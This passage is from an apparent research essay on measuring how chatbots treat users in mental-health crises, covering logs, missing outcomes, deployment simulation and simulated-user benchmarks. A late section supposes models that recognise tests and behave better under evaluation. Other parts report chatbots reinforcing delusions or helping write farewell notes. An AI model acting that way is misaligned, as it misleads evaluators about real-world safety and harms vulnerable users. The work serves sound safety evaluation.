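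*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. For example, it estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce an answer of at least 6,000 tokens (word fragments) by finding the longest 10% of answers, then the longest 10% among prompts that reach that length, and so on:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 ≈ 0.023%.

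This took 3,700 answers. Plain sampling would have produced fewer than one such case on average in the same number.

The prompts here were artificial strings generated with the help of a second language model, and switching to a different second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The paper describes its results as reference measures for comparing models and warns against reading them as rates in deployment.

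Both papers measure rare responses to a stated prompt or distribution of prompts, not the risk to a group of people. Model A fails in one crisis conversation in five, so we could observe its failures without a special method once we had found the crisis conversations. To estimate the risk to people in crisis with either paper's method, we would need a set of prompts that represents what they write, including those who hide that they are in crisis. Choosing that set would require knowing who is in crisis, which the log doesn't record.

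## Allowing for what the logs leave out

Even if someone labelled every conversation in the log correctly, the evaluator would still be missing the people who gave up on the chatbot after it failed them, and would rarely know what happened to users after their last message. The replies would come from an older model than the one awaiting release. Some conversations would also be missing because users deleted them, the company never stored them, or nobody has permission to analyse them.

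### People who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues, who pointed out that an average can improve because badly served users leave, also built a model of the process. Each group changes from one round to the next as follows:

users next round = users now × ν + newcomers.

Here ν is the share of the group that stays, and it falls as the group's risk rises.

Suppose every user has one conversation a month. Users whom the model fails never return, and 10% of the rest leave for other reasons, so ν = 0.9 × (1 − risk). Each group settles at the size where departures equal arrivals:

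users = newcomers / (1 − ν).

If being prone to crises is a lasting trait, and 0.15% of newcomers have it, the failure rates of Models A and B lead to these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis users who stay each month | 72% | 88% |
| Crisis users' share of newcomers | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Crisis users' share of the log, once settled | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Average risk among newcomers | 0.130% | 0.133% |
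| Average risk in the log, once settled | 0.111% | 0.132% |

Model A's average risk falls by about 15% without any change to the model, because the log now contains far fewer people in crisis.

With group labels, the evaluator would still find a crisis risk of 20%, but only because everyone in this group faces the same risk. If Model A instead failed half of these people in 40% of their conversations and never failed the other half, the half it failed would leave much faster. The crisis risk in the log would then settle at 7%, even with perfect labels, while the risk for newcomers would still be 20%. As a simple precaution, the evaluator can score each user's first conversations separately, before many people have had a reason to leave.

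The effect can compound if the developer retrains the model on data from its remaining users. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started out equal in size, and one classifier worked well for both. Small random differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, the next classifier worked better for the larger group, and more of the smaller group left. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With distributionally robust training, it stayed at about 80%.

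They also collected feedback on text autocomplete systems from 1,000 online workers, who each retyped ten tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. They asked whether the workers would keep using the system and fed the answers into the retention model. In the model's projections, robust training raised retention for African-American English from 70% to 85% and slightly lowered it for Standard American English. However, they didn't observe any users leaving, and the workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

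In the model, people leave a product that serves them badly. That assumption is plausible for autocomplete, but it may be wrong for a chatbot that encourages dependence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 chatbot users who reported psychological harm. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is only a correlation, but if some harmed users stay longer, the log will contain too many of their conversations rather than too few.

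### Outcomes that nobody records

A reply can look fine to a grader and still leave the user worse off. To detect this, the evaluator needs to know what happened to the user afterwards, but usually has that information for only some users, if any. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that these missing outcomes can prevent the evaluator from telling which of two models has the worse tail.

Suppose we know an outcome, 0 or 1, for a quarter of a population, and the known outcomes are half zeros and half ones. One predictor always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. Both have a 50% error rate on the known cases.

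| | Always predicts 0 | Always predicts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in known cases | 50% | 50% |
| W at α = 50% if all hidden outcomes are 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| W at α = 50% if all hidden outcomes are 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

If all the hidden outcomes are 0, the first predictor is wrong in only 12.5% of all cases, and dividing by α gives 0.25. This resembles the earlier argument that identical logs allow different group risks, but here group labels wouldn't help because the losses themselves are missing.

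To get a narrower answer, we have to assume something about the hidden outcomes. Mansouri limits how far their odds can differ from the odds of known outcomes among people with the same recorded features. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the limit is a factor Γ in either direction. If p is the probability among known cases, the probability among hidden cases must lie between

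p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

With Γ = 1, hidden outcomes follow the same pattern as known ones. With Γ = 2 and p = 50%, the probability for hidden outcomes can be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

The bounds on W follow in three steps:

1. For each person with a hidden outcome, work out the loss under both possible outcomes.
2. For the upper bound, give the outcome with the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows. For the lower bound, give it the lowest.
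3. Combine these with the known losses and take the mean of the worst α share.

These bounds are sharp, and more data of the same kind can't close the gap between them. In a simulation with Γ = 2, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 narrowed the 95% certificate from 0.61 to 0.15, but a range of 0.09 would remain even with unlimited data.

The same limit on the odds works for a simple average. Suppose clinicians follow up 300 of Model B's 1,500 crisis conversations and find that six, or 2%, ended badly. With Γ = 2, at most 3.9% of the other 1,200 ended badly, and the overall rate is at most 3.5%. With Γ = 3, the limit for the other 1,200 rises to 5.8% and the overall limit to 5.02%, which is just over the 5% allowed. So even before allowing for sampling error, we can certify Model B only if we believe that the odds of a bad outcome were less than about three times as high among the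 people the clinicians couldn't reach as among those they did.

We can't estimate Γ from the log, but we can ask experts for a plausible range for the hidden rate of bad outcomes. If 10% of known outcomes are bad and experts think the hidden rate lies between 5% and 20%, the smallest Γ that allows this is 2.25. Following up a random sample of the hidden cases would be better. The limit can also mislead when failures are rare. If a few dozen known cases include no bad outcomes, the estimated probability among them may be exactly zero, and the formula then makes the hidden probability zero too, however large Γ is, even though so few cases can't rule out bad outcomes elsewhere.

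Mansouri tested the method on loans, where the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Three models predicted default, and the loss was the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. On the worst 5% of accepted applicants, one model looked clearly best, with a loss of 0.66 against about 0.80 for the others. Its estimated figure for all applicants was 0.81, the worst of the three. That estimate relies heavily on extrapolation, because 46% of the applicants had credit scores below the lender's minimum and none of them had received a loan.

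A second test used only loans with known repayments and hid about 55% of the outcomes, in 20 different ways. With the correct Γ of 3, the bounds on the worst 5% settled 37 of 60 comparisons between models, all correctly, but the bounds on the worst 10% settled none. Assuming Γ = 1 settled all 120 comparisons, but got 16 of them wrong.

The evaluator can also pay to recover some hidden outcomes. Mansouri ranks cases by multiplying the range of probabilities that Γ allows by how much the outcome would change the loss above the tail's threshold, then dividing by the cost of finding out the outcome. Recovering about 16% of the hidden repayments in this order narrowed the gap between the bounds at a fixed threshold by a median of 61%, compared with 16% when cases were chosen at random. Choosing the least certain predictions didn't narrow the gap at all, because a forecast near 50% has almost the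 same squared error whether or not the borrower repays.

For pass/fail outcomes in a chatbot log, uncertainty about the outcome is a good guide to which conversations to follow up, because every failure adds the same loss. With Γ = 3, following up a conversation with a 20% chance of a bad outcome is worth about 130 times as much as following up one with a 0.1% chance. Clinicians should therefore start with the conversations that look most dangerous.

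The method requires some known outcomes for every kind of person, so it provides little information about people who never tell anyone how they are. Following people up can also expose sensitive information, so they would have to agree to it, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.

### Replies from an older model

An evaluator usually wants to know how a new model will behave, but the log shows how users fared with an old one. This is a case of *off-policy evaluation*, which *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as estimating the results of one policy from data that another produced. A policy is any rule for choosing actions, such as a chatbot's way of replying.

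OpenAI's answer is Deployment Simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in detail:

1. Pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a grader based on GPT-5 Thinking check them for known kinds.
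4. Treat the rate of each kind as a forecast, and compare it with the rate in real traffic after release.

The researchers tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, fixing the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. Three of the categories matter most for vulnerable users.

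| Failures per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. The rate for emotional reliance more than doubled, and the simulation did not predict an increase.

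The method did better elsewhere, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. Williams and colleagues also looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts predicted it in seven. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

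Williams and colleagues break their results down by kind of failure and never by group of user. Their rate for self-harm is a share of all replies, so it doesn't tell us how often the model fails people in crisis. We can get a rough ceiling by dividing it by the group's share, as before. If OpenAI's 2025 figure of 0.05% of messages still holds, and applies to the traffic in this study, unsafe help with self-harm could have followed at most

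3.7 / 50 ≈ 7%

of the messages with suicidal content. The ceiling covers only dangerous assistance, not cold or useless replies, and any failures that the grader missed would raise it.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that affects only messages with suicidal content would have to occur in about 1% of them to reach that rate. An evaluator could replay more of these messages, though, by using a group classifier to select them before the new model replies and then correcting for the extra sampling, as in the earlier section on review. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for rare failures in general.

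Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. With about 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts picked the better of two models in 64% of comparisons, versus 50% for guessing.

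That is useful for conversations as old as these, but is weaker evidence about crises. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, say people might be expected to volunteer fewer of their sensitive chats. About 67% of the conversations had at most two user messages, which leaves little room for distress to emerge gradually. At a share of 0.15%, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 150 crises, and possibly far fewer. However, clinicians outside the company can read WildChat and label those crises, and anyone can replay the same openings with models from different developers.

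### What the user would have said next

Replay covers only one reply at a time, so we can grade the new model's reply but can't see how a person in crisis would have answered it. Suppose a user writes that nobody would miss them. The old model offers a platitude, and the user changes the subject to dinner. A better model might have asked what they meant, and they might have described a plan. The log doesn't contain that message, so replay can't test how the new model would handle it. A worse model might have made the user more desperate, and the log wouldn't contain that conversation either.

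Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. They also estimated that, if they had reproduced the technical setup of ChatGPT perfectly, the difference between old and new conversations would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4. Both findings concern rates over all traffic, which can stay the same while a few crisis conversations go very differently.

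The failure rate per reply also understates the risk over a whole conversation. If a model fails in 2% of replies to someone in crisis, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in seven replies is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%.

If we have some outcomes, we can use them to estimate the effect of a new policy by reweighting. Take 100 crisis conversations. The old model asked about the user's safety in 20 of them, of which two ended badly. It didn't ask in the other 80, of which 24 ended badly. If the new model would ask 90% of the time, the estimated rate of bad outcomes is

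0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%,

compared with 26% under the old model. This assumes that the old model didn't ask mainly when the danger was lower, and that the new model's questions work as well as the old ones. It also works only for coarse descriptions of a reply. Two models almost never write the same reply word for word, so there would be nothing to reweight.

Distributionally robust off-policy evaluation also considers the worst case among changes that can't be detected from the log. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) separates changes in the situations where a policy acts from changes in the results of its actions. Earlier methods used a single limit for both.

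Suppose the 12% above combines a rate of 8% for people who state their crisis openly, who make up 80% of the group, with 28% for people who only hint at it. If hinting users could make up as much as 40% of the group after release, the worst case is

0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 28% = 16%.

If every rate could also be a quarter higher because people react differently to the new model, the worst case is 20%. An evaluator can report all three figures so that readers can decide how much change to allow for.

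Such an allowance seems prudent, since *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) warns that a policy that is best on the logged distribution can perform arbitrarily badly after a shift. But the robust estimate still needs a log that covers uncommon situations, because the worst case may put extra weight on them. If the old model never asked hinting users about their safety, we can't estimate from the log how they would answer. We would need to test the new model with people, or with simulated users who can reply.

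### Conversations that never reach the evaluator

Even OpenAI's researchers couldn't use all of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' apps, and conversations with file attachments. People who want to keep a crisis secret may well be more likely than others to use a temporary chat or delete the conversation afterwards. If so, the logs would be missing a larger share of crisis conversations than of conversations overall.

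The earlier bound for undetected crises also works for missing ones, since the model might have failed in all of them. With Model B's 2% and a tenth of crisis conversations missing, the ceiling is 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%. It stays within 5% only if no more than about 3% are missing. We can get a lower ceiling by assuming a limit on the odds of failure, as with hidden outcomes. With Γ = 3 and a tenth missing, the risk is at most 2.4%, but people who delete conversations might be much worse off than Γ = 3 allows. A company could at least publish how many conversations it excludes and why, since it can count them without reading them.

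Users themselves can supply some of the missing conversations. Moore and colleagues recruited volunteers through a survey, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The 19 participants' logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model labelled the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time. Two researchers also checked all 81 messages that the model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them.

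These logs provide information that ordinary logs lack. The participants, or relatives who shared the logs, had already reported harm, so the researchers didn't have to infer it from the text. The researchers also knew at least one outcome, because one participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Journalists had investigated the events described in some other participants' logs. Many of the logs were also long enough to show how beliefs developed over months, which a single replayed reply could not show.

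The chatbot responded to suicidal messages by discouraging self-harm or referring the user to outside help in 56% of cases, and by encouraging or facilitating self-harm in 10%. But we can't treat 10% as the failure rate for people with suicidal thoughts. The study included only people who had reported harm, so it left out people whom a chatbot had helped through a crisis. The 69 messages also came from at most 19 people, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, now an old model.

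Many harmed people are missing too. Someone who still believes a delusion may see nothing to report, and someone who has died can't volunteer, although their family might. Moore and colleagues left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions, and some participants shared only part of their history. The only four participants who gave their age and sex were three men and one woman, all between 30 and 55, so we can't learn much about teenagers from the study.

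Volunteered logs are therefore poor for estimating rates but useful as test cases. An evaluator can run a group classifier on them to see which troubled users it misses, or plant them in a copy of the log to test whether a search finds them. If the classifier misses many of these users, it isn't good enough. A high score is less informative because the researchers kept only logs in which they could see signs of delusion, so the classifier might still miss people whose conversations look ordinary throughout.

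## Testing with simulated users and expert-written conversations

A volunteered log shows how someone wrote to an older model, but not how they would reply to a new one. To see a whole conversation with a new model, an evaluator can invent users in crisis. The evaluator decides who belongs to the group when writing the characters, so a user written as suicidal counts as suicidal even if they never mention it. An evaluator can also get 59 crises from 59 invented conversations, instead of reading about 39,000 randomly sampled conversations from the log to find that many.

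The drawback is that the results describe invented people. How well they apply to real users depends on how the evaluator builds the test and chooses the characters.

### Building the test

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, is a typical example. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the following process:

1. Write the profiles. Clinicians set the suicide risk of 100 invented people: 30 high, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 with none, as controls. The team assigned other traits at random, including age, isolation and willingness to disclose. Language models drafted the biographies and clinicians checked them.
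2. Simulate the conversations. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play one of these people. It talks to the chatbot under test for up to 30 turns, and each profile has two conversations.
3. Grade them. Another language model works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes/no, starting with the most serious harms. This produces a separate rating for each of five skills, such as detecting risk and guiding the user to human care.
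4. Check the results against people. Clinicians grade some of the same conversations, and the team compares their ratings with the model's.

Early simulated users wrote flawless paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues now tell them to leave if they don't expect any more useful information, and many leave, apparently frustrated.

Experts can also write the user's messages. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. The model under test writes all the replies, and the user's next message is the same whatever the model says. This makes models easy to compare, but a good question can never lead the user to reveal more.

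### Transluce's evaluation

In August 2026, Transluce published what it describes as the largest independent test of this kind so far. It ran 157 simulated users against 77 model variants from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges graded more than 50,000 conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with over 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the other half, which Transluce identified during the work, are less clear-cut.

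The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, the range was 69 to 82%. Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and found that these models connected users with human support much more often than the older ones.

The remaining problems mostly arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Some models help write a farewell note, or a story about suicide that seems, from its details, to be about the user. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response, so a model may urge the user to seek support and still supply the text. This is better than supplying the text alone, but the note can still do harm even if the response includes a hotline number.

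The comparison across model generations is convincing because the same simulated users talked to every model, which would be impossible with real users. But Transluce wrote many of the profiles as difficult edge cases, so a rate of 36% doesn't mean that a model reinforces delusions in 36% of the real users who have them.

### What counts as a failure

Other recent tests have produced much better or much worse results, partly because they count different things. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used 200 profiles covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse and no risk. *Assessing AI Companion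 Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots through their public apps, using six profiles from Singapore, each in one version with suicidal thoughts and another with a suicide plan.

| Test | User's messages | Grader | Headline measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Language model trying to provoke a failure | Language model | Mean concern, from 1 (none) to 10 | 1.02 for the best of nine chatbots, 3.02 for the next |
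| Vowels and colleagues | Language model | Language model | Overall score out of 100 | 81 to 99 across 125 configurations |
| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians and crisis counsellors | Majority of three language models | Share of weighted criteria met | 41 to 88% across 25 models |
| Liao and colleagues | Language model | Language model | Conversations with any harmful reply | 47% and 48% for the two safest chatbots |

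Suppose a user asks for help with a goodbye letter, and the chatbot expresses concern, gives a crisis line and writes the letter. Transluce would record the help and the harm as separate behaviours. Rein and colleagues would award points for the crisis line. The letter might earn no points, but it could not lose any, because their scoring has no deductions. Liao and colleagues would probably fail the whole conversation, because under their scheme a good action never cancels a harmful one.

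Their rule is also strict because each conversation has 20 turns. A chatbot that made independent mistakes in only 3% of its replies would make at least one in

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

of conversations. That is close to the rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, although their mistakes in fact came in clusters of three or four per flawed conversation. The average was 1.4 to 2.1 harmful behaviours per conversation for these two and between 12 and 17 for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, so the apps differ far more than a count of flawed conversations suggests.

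Rein and colleagues' results show how much the choice of loss can matter within one test. The median model meets 71.4% of the weighted criteria but meets every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations. One reason is that every conversation has a criterion about safety disclaimers, which the median model meets 8.3% of the time. Few people would say a supportive, accurate reply failed someone in crisis because it lacked a disclaimer. The language model that drafted the criteria had a fixed list of topics that included disclaimers, and clinicians agreed with one another less on this topic than the automated judges agreed with the clinicians.

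Rein and colleagues' most quoted finding is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified for getting the user help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME, reported this as frequent failure to refer users to resources. But when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed action, 94.5% contained some route to human help, and 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service. In 8.0%, no route was adequate to the risk that the user had expressed. If the sample is typical, that is about 3% of all conversations where the model fully recognised the crisis. The 35.3% figure is also correct, but the 3% figure is closer to what most readers would understand by failing to refer someone.

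Longer replies also earn more points, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. The top model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. A simple adjustment for length moves it from first to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan needs a longer reply, but a person in crisis may not read a reply that long.

Scores near the top of a scale are less informative than they look. In K-Bench, the mean score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. Almost all the useful variation came from scores for risk exploration (whether the chatbot asks about the danger), which ranged from 22 to 93. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which used 610 conversations selected with clinicians, found the leading models statistically tied.

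OpenAI's newest test, MentalHealthBench, deliberately includes conversations that are not emergencies. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) describes work with more than 80 licensed experts on the full range of mental-health conversations, including everyday stress and difficult relationships. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports that the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria. This breadth is useful, but an evaluator concerned with people in crisis should look at the emergency conversations separately, because an average over all the conversations could hide this group again.

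### Hard tests and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's October 2025 tests show how results on hard cases compare with changes in real use. For each of three conditions, OpenAI chose more than 1,000 conversations that were especially likely to produce bad responses, and had an automated grader compare an updated GPT-5 with the August version. The last two columns show how much the share of unsatisfactory responses fell.

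| | August version, satisfactory | Updated version, satisfactory | Fall in failures, hard test | Estimated fall in failures, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. The table suggests that the relative improvement doesn't carry over exactly either, since the hard test shows a larger improvement in two of the three rows. That is plausible if developers improve most on the kind of case they test. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses, but we can't compare that result with the others because it has a different starting point.

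### Checking the simulated users and the graders

Most of these projects checked their automatic graders against clinicians, and the graders usually agreed with the clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. In K-Bench, the grader matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. A consensus contains less random error than one person's rating, so the higher figure doesn't show that the grader is more accurate than a clinician.

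High agreement can also come from easy questions. K-Bench's grader agreed with the clinicians on every item about clinical judgement, but if nearly every reply passes those items, a grader that always answered "pass" would do almost as well. On the severity of suicide risk, where the answer varies, agreement was 77.5% between the grader and the clinicians and 65.7% among the clinicians. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that ratings of single replies correlated only moderately, at 0.41 between clinicians and 0.49 between clinicians and the grader. Liao and colleagues asked six experts about the definitions in their scheme, which is a weaker check than comparing the experts' own grades of conversations with the model's.

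The simulated users need a separate check. In a study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians rated the realism of 488 exchanges and judged that 44% read as genuine and only 1% were clearly artificial. But simulated users can be believable as individuals and still represent the population poorly as a group.

Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users' messages with those of real people in 50 conversations with a mental-health chatbot, and found considerable overlap. However, the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded anyone who showed signs of risk. The comparison therefore covered only simulated users without risk, so it provides no direct evidence that the simulated crises resemble real ones.

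OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and gave Transluce anonymised descriptions of how people talk about mental health, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic and has published a dataset of them. This is probably the closest an outside evaluator has come to real crisis conversations at scale. But the scans could miss users who hide their distress, so these users had little influence on the patterns.

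The language model that plays the user can also affect the result. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced Anthropic's models with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both simulated user and grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean concern score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still the best score, but the rise is large on a scale that starts at 1, and we can't tell how much of it came from the new simulated user and how much from the new grader.

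### The developer interface and the app

Most evaluators test a model through its developer interface, which lets a program send messages and collect replies. The public uses an app, where the company may add instructions, filters or safety banners, or use a different model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps.

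Testing through the developer interface may be a fair guide to a model's written replies, but it misses the banners that the app shows to users. VERA-MH deliberately ignores pop-ups and any handover to human staff. Whether a banner should count depends on what the test is meant to measure. A banner may help a user find a crisis line, but it doesn't undo a reply that reinforces a delusion.

Transluce could test older models only through the developer interface, because the companies had removed them from their apps. The 69 to 82% figure for the older generation may therefore differ from what people experienced at the time.

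Spoken replies can differ a lot from written ones. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the same story from a distressed person hurt in a fight and collected 30 replies from each chatbot in each setting.

| Replies out of 120 | Developer interface, voice | App, voice | App, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the user to get medical care | 120 | 81 | 120 |
| Asked whether the user was safe or hurt | 0 | 49 | 55 |

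Shorter replies explain only part of the drop in medical advice, because GPT gave the advice less often when speaking even though its spoken and written replies were about equally long. The test used a single story about an injury, not a suicidal crisis. The developer interfaces also ran different versions of the models from the apps, which may account for some of the difference in the second row. But testing only through the developer interface would have been badly misleading about whether a chatbot asks about safety in this test.

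Filters can create a worst-served group. Rein and colleagues found that one model, as its provider served it, returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user's agitation escalated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that rewards refusals would have counted every empty response as a success.

### Choosing the mix of profiles

An average over simulated users depends on how many of each kind the evaluator creates. Clinicians chose equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-risk users for VERA-MH, and nobody claims that real users divide that way. Sword Health, the company behind the MindEval test, says the frequencies of its simulated patients' traits aren't "meant to be population-representative".

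Suppose we test Model B with three invented user profiles. The first states a suicidal intention openly, the second only hints at it, and the third presents it as fiction. Model B fails in 1% of conversations with the first, 3% with the second and 7% with the third.

| Share of open, hinting and fiction users | Average risk | Worst profile |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 2.0% | 7% |
| One third each | 3.7% | 7% |
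| 10%, 20%, 70% | 5.6% | 7% |

If the first row matches the mix among real people in crisis, its average of 2% is Model B's true crisis risk. An evaluator who wanted a demanding test might choose the last row and reject the same model at the 5% limit.

The risk for the worst profile doesn't depend on the mix, and no mixture of the three can exceed 7%. This makes it the more honest figure to report when we don't know the mix. It's also a cautious one, and sometimes a little knowledge is enough to improve on it. If we could show that at least half of real crises are open, the risk could be no higher than

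0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 7% = 4%,

which is within the limit. This assumes that every real person in crisis fits one of the profiles and fares as the simulated one did.

The worst profile is harder to measure than the average. Transluce's 50,000 conversations cover 157 × 77 = 12,089 pairs of a user and a model variant, or about four conversations per pair if spread evenly. Four good conversations in a row would not rule out a 50% failure rate for that user, and one failure would be weak evidence of a high failure rate. If a model had a true failure risk of 2% with every one of the 157 users, its worst profile would almost certainly show a failure rate of at least 25%, and would have a 31% chance of showing 50% or more.

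An evaluator can fix this by running more conversations, which is much cheaper here than with real logs. By the earlier rule, 59 conversations without a failure for each of the 157 users would show that each user's risk is below 5%. This takes 9,263 conversations per model, although a good model would need a larger test that allows some failures. The evaluator can instead combine similar profiles into a few groups declared in advance, such as all users with psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues averaged results within groups like these and found the most concerning behaviour with psychosis and mania, and the least with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

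### Users who hide their distress

Simulation has an advantage for testing how a model serves users who don't say that they are in crisis. The evaluator can instruct a simulated user to hide suicidal thoughts and still know that they are there, whereas running a classifier on a log can't provide that knowledge.

The evaluator also has to decide what the hidden user does when the chatbot asks a good question. The test rewards chatbots that ask if the profile allows the user to open up, but if the profile tells the user to deny everything, no chatbot can do well and the results are little help in comparing them. K-Bench's scores for risk exploration are probably the most relevant published results for these users, since asking is one of the few ways a chatbot can identify them. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes another test, which used 300 role plays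 designed by 50 clinicians. Models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

Grading can undo the advantage of knowing each simulated user's risk level. In VERA-MH, the grader sees the conversation but not the user's profile. If it finds no sign of suicide risk, it marks the ratings as not relevant, and the conversation drops out of the percentages. The same happens to the rating for guiding users to human care when a user denies having suicidal thoughts. Suppose 15 of the 60 conversations with high-risk users end in a denial. A chatbot could then get a perfect rating for guidance from the other 45, although the profiles list all 60 users as high-risk.

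Belli and colleagues helpfully report the share of conversations that were not relevant. Only 10% of the profiles have no risk, so a share well above 10% suggests that some at-risk users are missing from the results. It would be better to report a separate result for all users with at-risk profiles, whatever they disclosed.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a simulated user from a real one may behave better during the test. Suppose Model A recognised 90% of simulated users and never failed them, but failed in 20% of the other conversations, as it does with real people in crisis. Its measured risk would be

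0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 20% = 2%,

the same as Model B's true risk.

Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for signs that chatbots recognised they were in an automated audit and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it, and the nine models in that study are no longer new. A stronger check would compare how a model does on simulated openings and on replays of similar openings from real conversations. If it does much better on the simulated ones, either the simulation is too easy or the model can tell the difference, and in both cases the simulated score overstates how well the model serves real users.

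Developers can also train on a published test, deliberately or not. Vowels and colleagues keep their working materials private for this reason, and Rein and colleagues hold back half of their conversations. Keeping a test private helps keep its scores valid but makes it harder for outsiders to see which users the test leaves out. Publishing half seems a reasonable compromise.

### Profiles nobody wrote

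A test can't measure how a model treats the kinds of people it leaves out, so a good score doesn't carry over to them. Some omissions are oversights, but others are deliberate and defensible. Belli and colleagues left race out of their profiles because they feared that the language model would act out stereotypes. Rein and colleagues wrote only in English and assumed US crisis services, while Liao and colleagues wrote for Singapore, with users who mix languages.

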